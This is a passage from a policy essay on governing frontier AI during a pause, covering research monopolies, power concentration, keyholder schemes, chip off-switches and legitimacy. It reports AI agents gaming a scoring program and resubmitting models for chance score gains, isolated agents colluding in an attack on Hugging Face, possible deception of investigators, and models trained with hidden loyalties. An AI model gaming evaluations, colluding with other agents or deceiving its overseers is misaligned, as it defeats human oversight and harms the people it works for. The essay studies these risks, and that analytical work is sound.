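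Outsiders could not repeat the experiment closest to commercial practice, because only Anthropic had the model being trained, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours developing training data for this early version. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

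Researchers who use a company's models also depend on its rules. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* says that Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade its model's answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but such a rule could spoil a safety experiment without the researchers knowing. During a pause, governments could require companies to give qualified researchers reliable access to their models, including supervised access to early versions.

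If AI agents do much of the research, whoever has the most computing power can run the most agents. That favours a single well-equipped laboratory, but copies of the same model tend to propose similar ideas. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on published work. Five laboratories that all used Claude might therefore explore fewer ideas than one laboratory that used models from several developers.

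It is unclear how much this lack of variety matters. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents made much more progress when each had a different starting point. But in the August study, starting from human ideas did not improve the results, and exploring a wider range of methods was not associated with higher scores. The agents in both studies had a clear score to improve, and variety may be more useful for problems where nobody knows how to measure progress.

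Those problems also make mistakes harder to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could appear convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents detect, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. The research agents and the monitor were all Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. A second laboratory would provide a better check if it used another developer's model and designed its own tests.

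### Studying existing models

Critics of a long pause say it would leave safety researchers without realistic systems to study. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, the agents' best method worked very well on small open models but gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Some faults may also appear only when agents work for days, and Chen and colleagues warn that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

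Researchers still have plenty to study in existing models. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company already sells. Researchers could therefore study why these failures happened without training anything larger, provided the companies kept the models and let people examine them.

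This reply weakens as researchers solve the problems in existing models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict which new faults will appear in the next generation of models from how faults developed in earlier generations. Researchers could build such a system during a pause and test it on past models, but not on models beyond the pause's limit. A pause that authorised nobody would therefore slow safety research less at first than later.

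### Investigation by outsiders

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn from a laboratory that cooperates. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they took no payment from OpenAI. They reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how to fool the program that scored their test.

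OpenAI set important limits on the investigation. The seven questions it agreed to in advance did not cover how the behaviour arose during training or whether the planned safeguards would work. It could also remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI published its own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen these findings beforehand and did not check them.

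The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed errors in its analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI had planned for two days of work but invited the team back twice, and the additional data led to substantial revisions that made the account more accurate than a single short visit would have allowed.

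According to The Decoder, METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In a separate assessment of risks at AI companies, METR (2026) reported that deeper access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

A treaty could guarantee outside investigators access to an authorised body's work, so they would not need an invitation. But they would also need experience with advanced models, which is hard to get if one laboratory controls them all. If there were several laboratories, scientists from one could investigate another, though the laboratories might prefer to avoid scandals that threatened their shared permission to do research.

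Independent teams could also work at a single site. In psychology, separate laboratories already pool staff and money for large replication studies, an approach that *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* calls "Big Team Science". Teams with their own funding could run experiments on an authorised body's models without removing the weights from the site. This would add fewer opportunities for theft than setting up new laboratories. The teams would be independent only if the body's managers could not choose them, reject awkward experiments or suppress the results. Security reviewers would still have to withhold some details, so an outside panel with access to the full results could check that the reviewers were not hiding the body's mistakes.

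## Abuse of a research monopoly and ways to divide control

Managers who can suppress an awkward result can also hide how they use their models. A body with exclusive research rights could end up with the most capable AI while the law stopped everyone else from catching up. Critics worry most about power concentration, in which a few people gain so much control over others that normal checks can no longer undo it. Those people might be the body's leaders, its largest member or its host country's government. A pause could also give unusual power to companies that do no restricted research.

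### Abuse by leaders and staff

A director of an authorised body who wanted more power than the treaty allows could start by using an unreleased model for unapproved work, such as searching government networks for security flaws. In the body's records, this might look like an ordinary test of hacking ability. The director could then tell member states that the model was weaker than it was, to avoid tighter controls. As AI agents took over more of the research, fewer employees would be able to notice or object. Finally, the director could train the next model to secretly favour the director's interests. A few engineers who controlled the training data could do the same for themselves without the director's knowledge.

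Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in 2025. Anyone who seizes a government today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that check. The risk grows if AI systems are loyal to an institution's leaders, if they have hidden loyalties, or if a small group has exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup.

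A research monopoly makes exclusive access much more likely, because the law forbids anyone else to develop the same abilities. However, a powerful model in a laboratory does not by itself give the director military force. If the laboratory's computers had no connection to outside networks, as in the MAGIC proposal, the director would have to smuggle the model out or find a government willing to use it.

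### A dominant member or host government

A member state with enough votes could steer the body without breaking any rules. MacAskill's plan gives the United States a majority on ordinary decisions, which would include most spending and research priorities. The draft treaty in his Forethought proposal requires a two-thirds vote for some of the more dangerous powers, such as ruling that an outside country is no longer in good standing, which would cut it off from all AI-related trade. If companies bought all the shares on offer, the United States could reach two thirds alone and threaten any outside critic with this penalty. Members would also find it hard to leave, because they would have given up their own frontier projects and the treaty lists the ability to buy advanced chips as a benefit of membership.

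The host government could act faster. Its police could occupy the buildings, expel the foreign staff and order the remaining engineers to keep working. Spreading data centres among countries, as the American consultants of 1946 planned to do with atomic plants, would leave the other members some hardware. But MacAskill's plan would still put half of the computing power in the United States.

A government might also take control through existing law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government ran all AGI development. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, it might let the president buy up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although it is disputed whether this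 would work without Congress or the courts.

A small neutral host such as Singapore would be less able to exploit a model it had seized, but also less able to protect the laboratory from a great power. Any host's intelligence service could secretly copy the results instead of seizing the building, and the other members might never find out.

### Market power of existing developers

Companies that already sell frontier models would face no new rivals at the frontier during a pause. Whether they become "privileged monopolists", as an article in Mint warns they could, depends partly on how many have similar models. If several do, they will still compete on price. If one is clearly ahead when the pause begins, it may stay ahead for years. Customers would also find it harder to switch after buying chips with one company's model fixed in the silicon. Regulators would decide which models the new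 chips could run, so companies would have a strong reason to lobby them.

A supplier could silently give worse answers to suspected competitors. Anthropic had such a policy but withdrew it. Customers can punish this behaviour only if they can switch to another supplier. Smaller developers might eventually provide an alternative by improving their methods. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in about four years. A pause that also banned research into better training methods would protect the established companies for longer.

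Governments could cap prices or require companies to serve every customer on equal terms. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson also suggest requiring a developer with a large lead to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much "effective" compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a tenfold gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap could last much longer during a pause, but rivals would at least have a model to sell. However, selling the weights would mean thieves could steal them from more companies.

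### The case against one Western project

Hadshar and Davidson's main question was whether Western countries should merge their AGI development into a single project. Their best guess is that this would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They call this judgement very uncertain and kept it when they updated the paper in March 2025.

The argument that a single project could abuse its power begins with the loss of competitors. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to offer good AI to the public at a low price, so everyone else would become weaker relative to it. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to several.

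These changes make a coup easier. Leaders could keep the best systems to themselves, since no competitor would force them to sell, and outsiders would be less likely to discover a hidden loyalty. Hadshar and Davidson accept that good design could help. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying or investing in the media. However, a powerful project could abandon these policies, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan strong enough to solve this problem.

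They also doubt that the benefits would make up for the danger. A merger would end racing between Western companies, but regulation could also reduce it, and companies sometimes compete to appear safer by publishing research or examining each other's systems. Pooling chips might increase the American lead over China and leave more time for caution, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects, or even to blockade Taiwan. A single project would be harder to steal from, but thieves would try harder because what they could take would be more valuable.

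This conclusion depends on how likely each danger is. In Forethought's paper, Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. MIRI's researchers think it is much higher, so they would give more weight to anything that reduced racing or theft. Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. For example, only a central project might be secure enough, or regulation might fail to slow the companies. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

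### The same argument under a pause

Hadshar and Davidson compare projects that are all building AGI. During a pause, the law would already stop unlicensed companies from racing, so a monopoly would do less to prevent it. A few licensed laboratories might still compete, but a common limit on their speed could restrain them. The case for exclusive research rights is therefore weaker than the case for one Western project.

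The monopoly's power would depend on how far its models exceeded the limit set for everyone else. MAGIC would start with models at about GPT-4's level, which are weaker than those people can buy today, so its leaders would gain little power from them at first. But if a body kept training larger models for ten years while everyone else paused, it could build a larger lead than any company could keep under ordinary competition. The public would still be using the old models, and outside experts would gradually lose the knowledge they needed to judge the new ones.

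A pause also brings inspectors and chip records, which could make a power grab easier to detect, but the same system would stop anyone from building a rival project to resist the monopoly. The greatest advantage of a body under a pause is that it does not need to deploy its models. A treaty could confine them to the laboratory and forbid governments to use them, terms that a project racing for an advantage from AGI could hardly accept. A research monopoly could therefore be safer than the project Hadshar and Davidson criticise, but only if its models stayed close to the pause's capability limit and never left the laboratory.

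MIRI's researchers answer concerns about concentrated power by arguing that unrestricted development would concentrate it more. If one company or country built superintelligence first and controlled it, others might never be able to resist. This is a good reason to prefer a pause to a race, but it does not support a monopoly, and MIRI's treaty gives nobody exclusive research rights. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in no lower for a halt than for lightly regulated companies, so their ratings only partly support MIRI's argument.

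MacAskill replies that an international monopoly can restrain the country that would otherwise lead. Each member fears domination by the others, so it will insist on checks. He adds that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, which makes the median leader of a coalition safer than one leader chosen at random. If nine leaders each had an independent 10% chance of wanting to become a dictator, the chance that most of them did would be about 0.1%.

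But that argument treats all nine leaders as equals, although MacAskill's voting rules give them unequal power. An American president with such ambitions could win every ordinary vote alone. The other members could protect the project only by voting on major decisions or by using physical controls such as shutdown switches. MacAskill's reply is therefore most convincing if the alternative is a project run by the United States alone.

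### Separate duties and outside audit

A research monopoly could avoid the conflict of duties that damaged the US Atomic Energy Commission if one organisation did the experiments, another licensed them and a third inspected the laboratory. The three organisations would need separate budgets and appointments, since a director who controlled the inspectors' pay could still put pressure on them.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar division inside a US government project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to refuse a large training run. One team would audit the project's safety work, and another would estimate the risk of catastrophe. The people estimating the risk would not manage it, because managers have to weigh danger against benefit and may adjust their estimates to suit the decision they prefer. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council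 had recommended keeping the two tasks distinct but advised against giving them to separate staff, who might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests weekly meetings to reduce that problem.

One possible model for the board is the agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Such a board would be a useful check on careless managers, but less useful against a president whose allies controlled the Senate. Foreign governments would also have no vote on it.

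Foreign inspectors would be harder for the host to control. A treaty could give American and Chinese officials the same access to an authorised body as AI Frontiers proposes for private companies. A Chinese inspector would have a strong reason to report an American attempt to take over the laboratory. The host could expel the inspectors, but doing so would warn the other members.

To find a hidden loyalty in a model, auditors would have to run the model and trace who had changed its training data, as well as read written records. Even then, they could miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances. OpenAI's investigators could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. A treaty could require the authorised body to keep every important model in working order so that auditors can run it.

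### Limits on internal use

A laboratory can misuse a model that it never releases. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require the board's approval before the project used a new model internally, even to help with research. The board would also vote before and after pretraining, and whenever the model was to gain access to more data, computers or other systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and approval would require more than a simple majority. The board could permit one use, such as safety research, and refuse others.

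These votes concern technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves power concentration outside the scope of her paper and would keep the board out of strategic decisions as far as possible, so a model that faithfully helped a president to rig an election might pass every test. An authorised body would need further rules on who could give its models instructions and for what purpose. It could require two people from different departments to open each session with its most capable model. It could also send the inspectors a record of every session.

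Employees would often be the first to notice misuse. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, even a junior engineer could stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The engineer might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and the board would take over a few hours later if the danger seemed real. An employee with a less urgent concern could take it to an independent panel and have somebody else present it, so that managers would not learn who had complained.

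A saboteur could abuse the right to halt a run, so longer stops would need approval from more senior people. The right would also protect the public less as AI agents replaced employees. If only the director's closest colleagues were left in the laboratory, there might be nobody who wanted to stop a run.

### Custody of weights and hardware locks

Dividing the encrypted weights among the founding members, as MacAskill proposes, would protect a stored model after a seizure but do little to protect one already in use. The body could reduce this danger by running its strongest model only for short, approved sessions.

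Shutdown switches have a different weakness, because a remote signal needs a connection that a secure laboratory may not have. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the data centres in her project to be cut off from outside networks, so the president would have to order a halt through a designated employee. During a seizure, the occupying forces could prevent that employee from acting.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop working unless someone keeps authorising them. Thousands of small security circuits inside each chip would control essential functions. Each circuit would generate a random number and send it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser would sign the number with a secret key to create a licence, which the circuit would check using a matching public key. A valid licence would add to the circuit's allowance of operations. When the allowance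 ran out, that part of the chip would stop working. Switching the power off would also reset the allowance to zero.

A host that seized the data centre could then do only as much computing as the last licences allowed. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken connection would not stop legitimate work. If they lasted a week, 100,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second could do about 6 × 10²⁵ operations before the licences expired, or about 5% of the illustrative five-month training run. The host could not finish a new frontier model, but it could run the existing ones for a week. Isolated data centres could use this system too, because couriers could carry the random numbers and licences on storage devices.

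Petrie estimates that each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion. A government that helped to design or manufacture the chips could have planted a weakness, so auditors would have to take some chips apart and compare them with the plans.

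The keys would also need protection. A thief who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Backups prevent this but give thieves more copies to target. Petrie therefore suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use a key, and that different batches of chips should have different keys. Existing chips do not contain these circuits, so governments would have to replace them first. The locks also do not restrict what the chips are used for, so a licence that allows a safety experiment would equally allow the director to search for flaws in a government network.

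### A right for several states to halt the work

A treaty could give a minority of members the power to stop research, so that no great power could block a halt by itself. If each of the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan had an independent 10% chance of wanting a needless shutdown in a given year, and any one of them could use the shutdown switches alone, the chance of at least one needless shutdown that year would be 61%. If three had to agree, it would be about 5%. Requiring three would still allow a quick response to real dangers, because if each member had an independent 70% chance of recognising one, at least three would do so more than 99% of the time.

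A host that had seized the laboratory would ignore an order to stop, so the members would need a physical way to enforce it. If the laboratory used Petrie's chips, they could refuse to issue new licences, but with ordinary chips they might have to cut off supplies, attack the computers electronically or even bomb the data centre. Building the data centre far from any city would reduce the number of people killed, but bombing a site in a nuclear-armed country could start a far worse disaster. The threat of bombing is therefore a poor substitute for locks that work without force.

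### Five keyholders and the problem of independence

Multi-party authorisation is a rule or technical lock under which an action needs the consent of a set number of independent keyholders. Suppose five organisations hold keys to an authorised body's computers, and four must agree before a training run can start. Capture means that an organisation comes to serve a government, a company or its own staff instead of its mandate. If each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of capture by the same person or group, the chance that an abusive run gets the four keys it needs is

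5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05%.

Suppose each keyholder also has an independent 10% chance of refusing a sound run. Two refusals are enough to block it, which happens with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%.

The table compares this with other rules.

| Keys needed | Abusive run starts | Sound run does not |
|---|---|---|
| **One, with a single keyholder** | 10% | 10% |
| **Three of five** | 0.9% | 0.9% |
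| **Four of five** | 0.05% | 8% |
| **All five** | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four keys instead of three makes abuse about 19 times less likely, but it blocks nearly ten times as many sound runs. That may be worthwhile, because researchers can revise and resubmit a rejected request, while a successful seizure of power may be irreversible.

As with joint decisions about safety, these low figures depend on the keyholders failing independently. That assumption is weak because an attacker chooses whom to target. A government that wanted four keys would focus on organisations that depended on it for money, trade or military protection. Most of MacAskill's founding members are American allies, so American pressure could affect several of them at once. If there were a 2% chance that one event captured all five keyholders, and each one's total chance of capture stayed at 10%, an abusive run would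 start about 2% of the time, more than 40 times as often as if they failed independently.

Keyholders can also stay captured. Suppose each has a 10% chance of capture every year, and nobody notices or replaces those who have been captured. After five years, the attacker has a 41% chance of controlling any given keyholder and about a 9% chance of having at least four keys. Vetting keyholders again each year would help, as would fixed terms for the officials who hold the keys, provided that the same government did not choose all their successors.

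Rival states are less likely to fall under the same control. The United States and China could each hold one key, with the other three going to a group of smaller countries, an inspection agency and an international court. An attacker would then need at least one of the two rivals' keys, but neither rival could block a run alone. The rivals might refuse sound runs more often, especially during a diplomatic crisis, so this safer arrangement would probably slow research.

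If all five keyholders used the same AI model to review requests, a hidden loyalty in that model could mislead them all, even if they came from rival states. Managers could also deceive honest keyholders by describing a harmful run as a safety experiment. The keyholders would therefore need their own inspectors inside the laboratory and tools that differed from one another's for checking what the managers told them.

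## Legitimacy: who consents and who is represented

Locks, inspectors and divided keys can stop an authorised body from abusing its power, but they do not give it a right to that power. The body would forbid scientists everywhere from doing certain experiments while doing them itself. A scientist in Brazil could reasonably ask why she should obey. The threat of sanctions would give her a reason to comply but would not show that the body was entitled to give her orders.

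*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. The paper's standard is for normative legitimacy. If an institution has the right to rule, its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalising disobedience, and other people have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. The standard requires less than full justice, because people who disagree about justice may still need a common institution.

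### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

The obvious source of a right to rule is the consent of governments, but Buchanan and Keohane think this is not enough. A government that oppresses its citizens has no legitimate authority to pass on. A small democracy may join an institution only because staying out would ruin its trade, so its consent is hardly voluntary. Requiring every state to agree would let a tyranny block a useful institution. A world democracy could avoid these problems, but the conditions for one do not exist. The two authors therefore combine several criteria:

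- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should consent to the institution and keep consenting.
- Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
- Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would do much better.
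- Institutional integrity means that its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals. The International Monetary Fund fell short in the 1990s, when it was more lenient towards borrowers with powerful patrons.
- Accountability means that the institution has standards to meet, and that those who judge it have enough information and can impose penalties. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the standards themselves.

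An institution can fall short on one criterion and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. But if it keeps withholding the information outsiders need to judge it, they can presume it is illegitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions like the World Trade Organization, which make rules but generally do not use force. They set aside the right to exclude others from the same activity by coercion, a stronger claim that philosophers usually make for states. A body with exclusive research rights would come close to claiming that right, so it should at least meet their standard.

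### Three designs compared

| Criterion | Treaty laboratory with exclusive rights | Council led by the United States and China | Body run by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent of democratic states** | Members consent by treaty, but other democracies do not | The United States consents, and other democracies can join later | No government has to consent |
| **Minimal moral acceptability** | Depends on how it treats researchers and how much danger it creates | The same, with more doubt about surveillance | Has little power to coerce, but may endanger the public |
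| **Comparative benefit** | Must do better than a complete ban or several supervised laboratories | High if both countries comply | Quick to set up, but cannot stop companies that stay out |
| **Institutional integrity** | At risk if members want profitable research | At risk if each country approves the other's favourite projects | At risk because members profit from what they regulate |
| **Accountability** | To member states, if they can see inside | Mainly to two governments | Mainly to owners and managers |

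The treaty laboratory does best on consent, but its monopoly is hard to justify. Its supporters would have to show that it produces safety knowledge that a complete ban would not, and that several teams could not do the same work as safely. Otherwise, it might still be legitimate for the treaty to ban dangerous training, but not to reserve it for one laboratory.

A council like the Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty does best on comparative benefit, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the Chinese government's consent cannot make the council legitimate, because China is not a democracy. But a ban without China would achieve much less, so Chinese participation still strengthens the council's claim to legitimacy.

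A company-led body has the weakest claim to legitimacy. In September 2026 Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, criticised the plans by Amodei and Hassabis, arguing that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts. She asked who would choose the evaluators working inside the laboratories, and suspected that Amodei's proposals might be meant to pre-empt regulation. She still welcomed a slowdown, but thought people would trust it more if the government called for it. She wanted to use the time to build an independent public regulator.

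Her argument is convincing when companies claim to decide for everyone, but less so when a company stops its own research, because stopping your own work doesn't require a right to rule others. A public regulator would solve only part of the problem, because American voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk but people in other countries cannot. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.

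### Countries and people without a vote

The nine founding members of MacAskill's project have about 9% of the world's population, and the United States and China together have about 21%. Either group would make rules for everyone else. India has almost 18% of the world's people, but under MacAskill's weighted voting it would receive about 0.9% of the equity unless it bought more. That is about half the average share of the eight smaller founding members.

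Defenders can reply that these countries have no say in the present race either, and that an accident could harm them just as badly. Stopping an activity that endangers every country does not require every country's consent. This is a good defence of the ban, but it does not cover the exemption for the authorised body, whose experiments would put outsiders at risk. Outside countries therefore have a stronger claim to a say in what the body may do than in whether the ban should exist. MacAskill's plan also weakens the argument that countries consent, because a country that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade, and many governments would feel they had no choice.

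A government gains little from having a vote if it cannot judge what it is voting on. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models or take a meaningful part in governing them, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A treaty could fund a technical team that works for smaller members and has the same access as American and Chinese inspectors.

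Governments may also have different priorities from their citizens. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use and govern AI, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the largest share. But the contributors chose to take part, so their answers do not measure public opinion.

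In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted to develop AI. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, about half said the same of the US military, and 44% said so of technology companies. The survey predates ChatGPT and covers only one country. It also measures legitimacy in the sociological sense, so even overwhelming trust in an authorised body would not prove that it had the right to rule.

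### Experts and acceptable risk

Suppose experts agree that an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and that it would otherwise lead to a treatment that saves 200 lives. On average, it would kill 100 people and save about 200. Someone who compares the averages would approve it, but someone who thinks it wrong to expose people to such a disaster without their agreement could refuse it without making a scientific mistake. Experts can estimate the danger, but their training gives them no special right to accept it for others.

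Public authorities could set a limit in advance and let experts check whether each experiment stays within it. American nuclear regulators took a similar approach in 1986, when they decided that a power plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. Engineers estimate whether a plant meets this goal. In AI the estimates are much less reliable, so whoever chose the assumptions would often decide the outcome. An authorised body could reduce this influence by publishing the full range of estimates and explaining why they differ. Elected representatives, or a panel of residents like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could then decide how cautious to be.

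### Freedom of research

In Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, governments promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" and recognise everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. China has ratified the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the treaty would not stop the US government from banning research.

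The covenant allows limits on this freedom if they are set out in law and serve only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020 the UN committee that interprets the covenant added that restrictions must be proportionate and that governments should choose the least restrictive measure that works. It also accepted precautions against unacceptable harm before the science is certain.

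A ban on dangerous training runs could probably pass this test. Governments already restrict work with smallpox in a similar way. Exclusive research rights are harder to defend. If visiting teams could work at the authorised site as safely as its own staff, excluding them would restrict their freedom more than necessary. The internationally governed "scientific preserves" proposed for the hardwired pause would fit Article 15 better if their managers judged applications fairly. A ban on research into better training methods would need a stronger justification than a ban on large runs, because it would affect scientists who work with equations and a few chips.

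This argument will persuade some governments more than others. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined countries' statements at the UN dialogue. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while a joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights.

### Acceptability to China

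*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with enough political independence to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators are part of a system led by the Communist Party, and local officials often protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. If a treaty required independent regulators, China might refuse to sign it, or might comply only in name.

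A more acceptable arrangement could follow China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside Chinese agencies that belong to party-led ministries. An AI treaty could require records that foreigners can check and competent regulators, without requiring those regulators to be independent of the party. Foreign inspectors would then need good access of their own, because they could not count on a Chinese regulator to defy the government.

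China also has more reason to join while it depends on foreign chips. Senior posts in a joint laboratory and a guaranteed share of the benefits might keep it in the agreement once it can make enough chips of its own. MacAskill's plan would let China join later under rules written by American allies, but China would probably find that less attractive.

At China's July 2026 conference on AI governance, the chair called on leading AI companies to develop the technology "with prudence" and wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The statement falls well short of a commitment to stop. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China hopes to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. Two rival authorities with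 different thresholds could each authorise research that the other prohibited.

### Centralised rules and centralised research

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to ask whether one global institution should govern AI. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues, and assess it against six considerations.

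| Consideration | What Cihon and colleagues conclude | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| **Political power** | Favours centralisation | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules |
| **Efficiency and participation** | Favours centralisation | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements made taking part expensive |
| **Slowness and brittleness** | Favours fragmentation | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
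| **Breadth against depth** | Favours fragmentation | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| **Forum shopping** | Could favour either | Campaigners left a slow UN process and won a separate treaty banning landmines |
| **Policy coordination** | Could favour either | The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer but encouraged the use of gases that warm the climate |

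Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the desired result. It helped campaigners against landmines, but powerful countries usually benefit more. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one organisation to another, and finally to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of an institution matter more than whether it is centralised. A well-designed central body with a coherent mandate could be useful, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better attempts. They recommend watching whether existing institutions cooperate, fill gaps and avoid contradicting each other before deciding whether to centralise further.

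Their study is about rule-making, so it does not settle how many laboratories should do restricted research. The savings they expect from centralisation come from fewer meetings and less duplicated administration, which have little to do with how fast scientists make discoveries. Other parts of their argument apply better to research. A company or government that wanted to influence restricted research would have one target instead of several, and one disaster at the only authorised laboratory could discredit the whole arrangement. Exclusive research rights would also make the choice between breadth and depth harder, because countries would have to give up their own research as well as accept common rules.

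Broad membership slows negotiation. In 1947, negotiators from 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach cuts of 38%. If an AI treaty also took 91 months, and the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, that compute would fall by a factor of more than 4,000 before anyone signed. A small group could therefore adopt urgent limits first and admit other countries afterwards.

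Members who joined later would need real power to change the terms, or the founders' temporary control would become permanent. All members could vote on the general rules and the acceptable level of risk, while a smaller board handled individual experiments and emergencies. The members could remove the board or reverse its decisions, but the board could stop a dangerous run without waiting for them to meet.

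### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, and its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. Neither body can license an experiment, inspect a laboratory or order a pause.

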